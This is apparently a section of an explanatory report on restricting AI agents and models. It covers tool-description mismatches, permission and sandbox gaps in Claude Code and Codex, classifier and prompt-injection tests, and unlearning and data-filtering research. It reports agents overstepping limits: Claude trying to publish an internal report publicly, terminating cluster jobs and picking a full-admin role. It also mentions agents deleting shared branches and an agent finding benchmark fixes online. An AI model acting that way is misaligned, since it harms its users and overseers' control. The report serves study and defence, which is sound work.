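Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed)

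The second condition covers undeclared side effects. In the paper's example, a tool described as a weather lookup also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An operator who blocked every tool whose description mentioned sending data elsewhere would leave this one enabled.

The researchers asked a language model whether each tool's description matched its code and, separately, whether the two conflicted. They used a further query to settle any disagreement between the answers. By this method, they found that 9.93% of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers had descriptions inconsistent with their code. Many of these tools could do less than their descriptions stated, so the share with hidden effects must be lower than 9.93%, not counting any the model missed.

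*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that checks tool servers for risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files, whether or not the server declares them. This is simpler than what Takashita cites the paper for, which is an audit for capabilities beyond those the servers declare. One part of the program searches the code and descriptions for suspicious words and patterns. Another runs the server in a container, sends it hostile inputs and records what it does.

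On MCPTox, the benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, the program flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%). The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but this counts only samples that contain the indicators the program looks for.

Huang and colleagues then tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers made by other developers. The text search flagged both servers written in Python and none of the seven in JavaScript, which it cannot analyse. The method that runs the servers flagged all nine, because it does not depend on the programming language. However, five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws differed. The test included no safe servers, so the score may partly reflect what any such server does when it runs.

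### What a deny rule covers

Blocking a tool in Claude Code may not block its effect. An operator can limit the agent's web-fetching tool to certain sites, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that this alone doesn't prevent network access, because an agent with a shell can reach any address. For a restriction that must hold, Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox's own list of permitted sites.

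The sandbox has the reverse gap. If an operator makes a file unreadable in the sandbox's settings, shell commands cannot read it but the agent's file-reading tool still can. Likewise, the sandbox's list of sites does not limit the web-fetching tool. An operator can block both routes to a file by writing the restriction as a permission rule and turning on the sandbox, since Claude Code adds its permission rules to the sandbox's limits. This still does not cover local MCP servers, so Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

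Within its scope, a deny rule overrides any rule that allows the same call, even a more specific one. The harness enforces it, so nothing in the prompt can change it. Anthropic's *permission modes* adds that deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. However, on a personal account with no settings managed by an organisation, a mod (a type of add-on) that the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

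The shell in Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, has a different name from Claude Code's usual one, so a rule against the usual shell might have missed it. Anthropic made deny rules for the whole shell apply to both. Rules that allow shell commands do not carry over, so a mistake about names is more likely to block a call than to permit one.

Codex is stricter by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs commands in a sandbox where they can write only to the current workspace and cannot use the network. Codex must ask for approval to exceed these limits. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including one for Codex's settings, which makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own restrictions.

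Codex can still search the web when an operator turns off network access for commands. The operator must separately disable its search tool, which by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. For connected apps and MCP servers, Codex always asks for approval before a destructive call if the tool is declared destructive. This safeguard depends on accurate declarations, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues found are not guaranteed.

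The two products also differ in what they do when they cannot enforce a limit. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox fails to start, although an operator can change this. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a newer system still in beta in May 2026, says that Codex on a Mac refuses to run a command if the sandbox cannot enforce the chosen policy.

An operating-system limit applies while a command runs, but the command's results can last longer. OpenAI warns that an agent with permission to write files can change a script that another tool or person later runs outside the sandbox. The agent can thus cause effects that its own commands could not. Operators therefore need to consider who will use the files an agent can change, as well as where those files are.

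Both companies also let operators withhold credentials. Codex's cloud version provides secrets during environment setup and deletes them before the agent starts work. In Claude Code, operators can list credential files and environment variables to hide from sandboxed commands. Either measure could remove the one effect in Takashita's inventory that only the shell could produce.

These documents are good evidence of what each company designed its product to do and which gaps it knows about, but they don't test whether the restrictions work. Both products also change often.

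### How the defaults have changed

Claude Code used to require approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when a person uses the agent in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Runs with no person present start in manual mode, and Claude Code blocks any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for that approval.

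Anthropic made auto mode the default mainly because people rarely refuse permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

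Many users had already weakened the manual checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Many of these rules looked narrow but allowed any program written in a particular language, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to approving every command. Auto mode ignores rules this broad so that the classifier can still review the calls.

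The classifier can also miss attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, so neither figure is an error rate for ordinary work.

Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, tested prompt injection for Anthropic in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against three Claude models without auto mode, and none succeeded with it. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer model. The reviewer made more difference in Codex than auto mode did for the Claude models, which resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs supplied the browser tools for both agents, so the test did not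 cover protections in the companies' own browser products.

Auto mode changes who reviews a call but does not limit what an approved call can reach. Claude Code's sandbox does set such limits, but it is still off by default. As of June 2026, OpenAI still kept the sandbox on and left approvals to the user by default, and the reviewer model was optional.

### Keeping answers from an agent

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work it can take to prevent an agent from having a single effect. The researchers tested whether coding agents benefit from memory systems, which store what an agent learned on earlier tasks. They ran Claude Code with a DeepSeek model on 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The tasks are real bugs whose fixes are public, so solving one is little evidence of skill if the agent found the fix online.

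With unrestricted web access and no memory system, the agent often found the solutions and completed 93.31% of the tasks. The researchers could not simply disconnect it, because some tasks require the agent to install software or test code that uses a network. They instead combined several restrictions:

- instructions in the prompt not to look for solutions
- a block on four tools, two for the web and two for working outside the current copy of the project
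- a program that inspected every request to the remaining tools, using seven main families of rules.

One family of rules only protected the checking program from interference. The agent kept its shell and file tools throughout, and it completed 73.16% of the tasks with all the restrictions in place.

The fall of about 20 percentage points suggests that the restrictions blocked many of the answers. Part of the fall may have happened because the prompt also forbade the agent to read online documentation, which programmers can normally use. The remaining 73.16% may include a few answers that got through, since Chen and colleagues describe their setup as closed-book but not fully offline.

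The researchers compared no restrictions with all of them together, so the results don't show how many answers the agent would still have found with only the web tools blocked. They evidently judged that blocking those tools alone would not be enough. Their seven families of rules reflect one team's judgment, and a different design might need fewer. An agent that could work offline, for example, would not need rules about websites.

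### What agents do after a block

A tool inventory shows which other routes an agent could take after a block, but not whether it would take them. Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to keep working. Anthropic says that when auto mode's classifier blocks a risky action, Claude looks for another route and usually finds a safer one or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

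Users often want the agent to look for another route. If the classifier stops an agent from deleting a whole folder, the agent might delete only the temporary files in it. But another route can also have the effect the block was meant to prevent, or a worse one.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. The agent had substituted a tool that would have completed the task but disclosed the report to the public. The case does not show an agent working around a rule, because the upload failed for technical reasons.

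Claude also took excessive actions in two other cases from Anthropic. In one, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught both. Even without a classifier, a limited credential could have prevented the second if it had left Claude without the authority to grant that role.

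Anthropic chose these three cases to illustrate auto mode's successes, so they cannot show how often it fails. Anthropic also keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour, which includes cases of agents deleting branches of shared code repositories.

The company has published figures from real use, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates cover only flagged sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have used Claude Code for different work.

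Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. This figure comes closer to measuring how restrictions work in practice, but it counts only the blocks. Measuring how often blocking fails would require checking, after each block, whether the agent went on to produce the same effect in another way. None of the published figures from Anthropic, OpenAI or Chen and colleagues described here includes that information.

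## Experiments on removing abilities from model weights

Tool lists, permission rules and reviewer models run on systems that an operator or developer controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model in their own harness without those controls. Filters and access rules around a model are interface-level gating, which gives no protection once the user runs the interface, so only changes to the weights stay with the model.

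Evaluators sometimes switch such filters off. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with closed American models. According to the US standards agency NIST, they disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards, which restrict the use of abilities the models still have.

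Publishing weights is irreversible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can "implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A company can correct a faulty permission rule in its next update, but it cannot correct weights that other people have already downloaded. Those people can also train the model further, so researchers test a removal method by doing some further training themselves and measuring how much of the ability returns.

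### Training a model to refuse

A language model acquires most of its knowledge and skills in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. To teach it to refuse, they reward it for declining certain requests. This changes how the model responds to those requests, but does not specifically target the underlying knowledge for deletion.

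Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that such training discourages a model from using an unwanted ability on common inputs but leaves the ability intact. An unusual prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that rarely change.

Several research groups have tried to make safeguards withstand this kind of tampering. In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid these safeguards. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.) Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents, and earlier studies found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards.

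### Unlearning

Unlearning also takes place after pretraining, but it aims to remove the knowledge. The developer prepares examples of what the model should lose (the forget set) and what it should keep (the retain set). Gradient difference, a common method, trains the model to predict the forget set worse while still predicting the retain set well. Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set in a random direction while keeping its activity on the retain set close to what it was before.

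Both methods lower a model's score on questions about the unwanted topic. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether the information was gone or only harder to reach. They define full removal in terms of a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. The process fully removes the answer if

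I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, the weights after unlearning should give no clue to the answer. If the organisation had dated from 1949 instead, they should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157, using facts where knowing some does not help anyone guess the others. They applied unlearning to all five groups, retrained the model on four of them and asked it about the fifth. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers in the fifth group, so any that came back must have survived in the weights.

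They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

on the group left out of the retraining. The main tests used Llama 3, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts came from pretraining and included the years of historical events, general exam questions and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge about weapons. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This result is for versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the material they were supposed to keep.

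The questions were multiple choice, and guessing among four options scores about 25%, so the recovery rate would be well above zero even if unlearning had removed every fact. But stronger unlearning did not help much. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the unlearned knowledge.

Two unlearning methods worked better on facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, fine-tuned the model on the birthdays and then tried to remove them. For gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate after retraining was below 35%, so accuracy must also have been below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, which suggests that these two methods had removed nearly all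 of the information. RMU again left most of it recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes than pretraining, and that these are easier to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

As with DIFFER's tests of debloated programs, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If the facts return, the unlearning method failed to remove them. The method may also have failed when the facts do not return, because it may have hidden each one in a different part of the network, where retraining on other facts would not uncover it. The test also requires independent facts, and Deeb and Roger note that a skill such as coding is hard to divide into independent parts.

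### Identical answers from different weights

Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if unlearning looked perfect from a model's output. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical.

Both models then received 500 steps of training on Korean. The formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. Even thorough testing of their answers before this training would not have revealed the difference, because the two had behaved almost identically. The result was the same when the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

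A third model also learned to imitate the oracle, but started from random weights instead of the bilingual model's. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both imitators had the same training target, so the other one relearned Korean faster because of what the bilingual model's weights already contained.

This suggested a way to make unlearning last. Developers often make smaller and cheaper models by distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an existing model's output. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a network with random weights. The new network learned the abilities the old one still showed, but little of what unlearning had suppressed. In some tests, it relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on the material.

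Distillation into a blank network costs a great deal of computing, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. If θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at zero nothing changes, and with both at one the model starts again from random weights. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one on ordinary training text. A higher α made the removal more durable, but this repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The researchers continued the repair until the model had regained at least 95% of its performance on the skills it was supposed to keep, or had gone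 through all the training data once.

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about two billion weights. The method again slowed the return of the biology and hacking knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark, but scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, were 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general performance. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining.

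### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning something. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on the same collection of text, with and without its documents about dangerous biology.

Their filter has two stages. The first clears any document that contains fewer than two words from a list of technical terms. In the second, a small language model selects which of the remaining documents to discard. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. The researchers replaced the discarded text so that every model trained on the same amount.

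The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, but had to change the test first. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, close to the unfiltered model's score of about 50%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in the models' general knowledge or reasoning.

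The researchers then trained the models on scientific text about the filtered topics for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. The main safeguard used for comparison was circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles made circuit breaking ineffective but did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

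On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models resisted direct interference with their internal activity less well than other forms of tampering. The interference failed when the models could not compare the answer options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' guessing rather than their knowledge. They concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, and mention that the WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

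A model that lacks certain knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with a web search tool could similarly look up the knowledge its developer had removed from the weights each time it needed it. The researchers point out that in such cases the model may add little, since a person could use the search tool directly.

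Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts. The two methods therefore address different weaknesses, and models with both did best overall. No model withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could use this weakness to their advantage by filtering sensitive knowledge out of the weights, keeping it in a separate database and letting only trusted users' sessions consult it. Access to the database would still be gated, but people who got past the model's other safeguards would not find the knowledge in the model.

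Filtering seems to work less well on general tendencies than on specific knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such set of models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. To explain this, they hypothesize that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can produce insults or try to comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge.

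### Confining a topic to part of the network

A filter can miss material it should remove or remove material it should keep, and both mistakes cause problems. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used could find 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A less strict filter would keep more harmless science, but also more hazardous material.

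Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried letting the model learn the unwanted topic in a place from which they could later delete it. They reserved a small part of each layer of the network for the topic and then treated the training text in three ways:

- Text that a classifier confidently labelled as unwanted could change only the reserved part.
- Text that it confidently labelled as wanted passed through the network with the reserved part set to zero, so the model learned to manage without it.
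- Text without a confident label could change the whole network, as in normal training.

After training, they set the reserved part to zero for good.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a test of removing an ability from a model with 700 million weights. The researchers chose 20 words related to virology and confined what the model learned from them to a small part of the network, which they then deleted. After they retrained the model on virology text, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 0.182 higher than an ordinary model's on text about dangerous biology, but only 0.032 higher on general text.

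Shilov and colleagues first tested their version on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. Data filtering became much less effective when it missed even a little Spanish, while the new method's effectiveness declined more slowly. Training on the unlabelled Spanish stories still mostly changed the reserved part of the network, apparently because the network was already processing Spanish there. The new method left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million weights.

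In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which left biology articles out of the training data, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same level of general performance, their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Their method needed about 6% more compute to reach that level.

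The researchers then trained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to part of the network, then deleting it | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, the knowledge returned completely in all four cases, and the methods differed only in how much text that took. The filtered models had to learn biology from biology texts, much as any model would. A realistic standard for removal is therefore that relearning a topic takes about as long as learning it for the first time, and RMU fell far short of that.

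These filtered models caught up after fewer than 100 million tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, withstood about 300 million. The results do not conflict, because the *Deep Ignorance* models were about 27 times as large and had to answer questions about specific facts, which may take longer to learn than the general vocabulary and style of biology articles.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

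In October 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro after deliberately limiting its hacking ability. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success) across hundreds of fields. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

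The company also trained a version without these cuts and gave both versions the same internal test. For each task, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual defences switched on. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The original Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

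The score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from K3 to its successor with the security data. It still rose by 47.7 points without that data, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can usually try more than one flaw.

General skill may explain much of the remaining increase. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory of what goes wrong, run the program and learn from the errors. Fixing bugs involves the same steps, and Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro extensively on such work. The test also supplied the code and a hint, so the model needed to remember little about the flaw itself. Filtered models could similarly answer biology questions when given an abstract.

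Other explanations are possible. The cuts applied to stages after K3's pretraining, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. More reinforcement learning may have made that knowledge easier to use. Some security material may also have escaped the cuts. Moonshot's comparison does not separate these explanations from general skill.

Kimi K3 offers some evidence that specialised data matters. It did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on output from Anthropic's Claude models, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. An American official has accused Moonshot of using Claude's output this way. If this explanation is right, K3 did poorly on hacking because it had too few hacking examples to learn from, and further training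 on ordinary coding may later have made up for much of that lack.

According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to keep open weights from extending the limits of what any AI system could do in hacking, not to remove the ability altogether, and it argues that open models also help defenders check old code. DeepSeek's higher score is consistent with that aim. The released model was still good at coding after the cuts, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

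### Disabling, deleting and never writing

The methods for changing weights have rough counterparts in software.

| Change to the model | Closest counterpart in a program |
|---|---|
| Training it to refuse | Taking a command off the menu and leaving its code in place |
| Unlearning | Disabling code that stays in the file |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | Writing a new program that copies what the trimmed one does |
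| Confining a topic to part of the network, then deleting it | Marking a feature's code and deleting it |
| Filtering the training data | Never writing the code |

Unlearning is weaker than the best ways of disabling code. With RAZOR, the operating system keeps the unwanted code from running, but after unlearning, no separate system enforces the restriction. The restriction consists of adjustments to the same weights that hold the knowledge, and anyone with a copy of the weights can adjust them again.

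The method of Shilov and colleagues comes closest to CARVE's deletion of marked code. However, a developer can mark a program's features years after writing it, but the researchers had to impose the network's boundaries from the start of training. Their method therefore cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Leaving a function out of a program gives a firmer guarantee than filtering a subject out of a model's training data. A program without a compression function will not acquire one by running on more files, but a model can learn a missing subject from new text or use a description of it in a prompt. It may also infer part of the subject from related skills. How far this happens probably depends on how much the wanted and unwanted skills have in common. Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from small models while largely preserving addition and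 subtraction. Moonshot wanted to keep general coding, which overlaps much more with writing exploits. Its situation was more like that of the researchers who kept sed's script option and so had to keep nearly all of sed's code.

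## How model weights differ from program code

Model weights have addresses, as program code does, but no labelled parts such as functions. A language model is a stack of layers that all read from and add to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron reads the stream, computes one number (its activation), and adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. Anyone with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, can switch off neuron 11,888 in layer 14 by setting its activation to zero. The weights file doesn't record what that neuron does or which other neurons it works with.

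The comparison with code therefore partly holds on this point. The usefulness of the addresses depends on whether each neuron has a single function, and researchers disagree about that.

### Whether neurons mix concepts

On x86 processors, the same bytes can form different instructions, depending on where the processor starts reading. Neurons seem to have a similar double meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Deleting this neuron to remove one concept would presumably damage the other.

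The leading explanation was superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. If concept i has strength fᵢ and direction vᵢ (a list of n numbers with length one), the layer's activations are

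x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

and later layers can read concept j from them as

x · vⱼ = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summing over every i other than j

The sum is interference from the other concepts, and it stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few concepts are active at once. In such a network, deleting one neuron would slightly weaken many concepts without eliminating any.

Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the autoencoder was not always necessary. By their measure, explanations built from neurons could be as compact as those built from the autoencoder's features.

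Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these "poles" had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain the other 2% to 4%.

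Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% figure is an informal estimate, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did mix concepts. The weakest neurons differ from token to token, just as a program leaves different functions idle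 in different runs, so the result does not mean that 92% of the neurons are bloat.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measure differs from Cammarata's, since a neuron could do two jobs on separate occasions without ever doing both at once.

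The "John" neuron is more like a shared function that two features of a program both call than like x86 code. The x86 comparison is limited because it depends on starting to read an instruction from the middle, and a neuron has no middle to start from.

### Replies to the new view

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, applied a similar test to 23 open models. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active group of neurons untouched. Counting that group, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate separately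 but had not published the results by late November 2026.

The same rise in loss may also mean more damage in a larger model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that GPT-4 could lose 95% of its internal mechanisms and still predict the most common words roughly right. If so, a small change in loss is weak evidence that the switched-off neurons were unimportant.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and would like to see results for nonsense, unfamiliar patterns and malicious prompts. This matters for removal because an attacker is likely to use unusual inputs, on which a neuron's usual description may not hold.

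In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, a neuron may have one clear function even though the stream it writes to mixes many concepts.

### From single neurons to whole abilities

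Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, a neuron having one job does not mean that someone can remove an ability by cutting out that neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could interpret them, but the fact had no single location. The same neurons may also be used for other facts, as the "John" neuron is.

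Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. They ran 10 million prompts through the model and estimated each neuron's influence on the likeliest next token, ŷ, as

|h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability the model gives that token. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked those that appeared together more often than chance would explain, and used the links to sort neurons into groups.

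They then tested each group, C, on new prompts. Let p be the intact model's predictions, p₋C its predictions with the group switched off, and pC its predictions with only the group left on in the layers under test, apart from a few neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. A group passed if

D(p ‖ p₋C) ≥ 0.7 and D(p ‖ pC) ≤ 0.2

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. In words, removing the group had to change the predictions substantially, and keeping only the group had to preserve them. A further check confirmed that the layers themselves mattered.

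One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Each neuron is in a different layer, and those six layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. Another group, of 42 neurons, handles multiplication but also supports division and converting kilometres to miles, so deleting it would affect all three.

In these groups, as in sets of gadgets, some members can be removed with little effect and others cannot. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Code and weights both contain redundancy, and in both the number of parts removed is a poor guide to the effect.

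### Experiments that delete parts of a model

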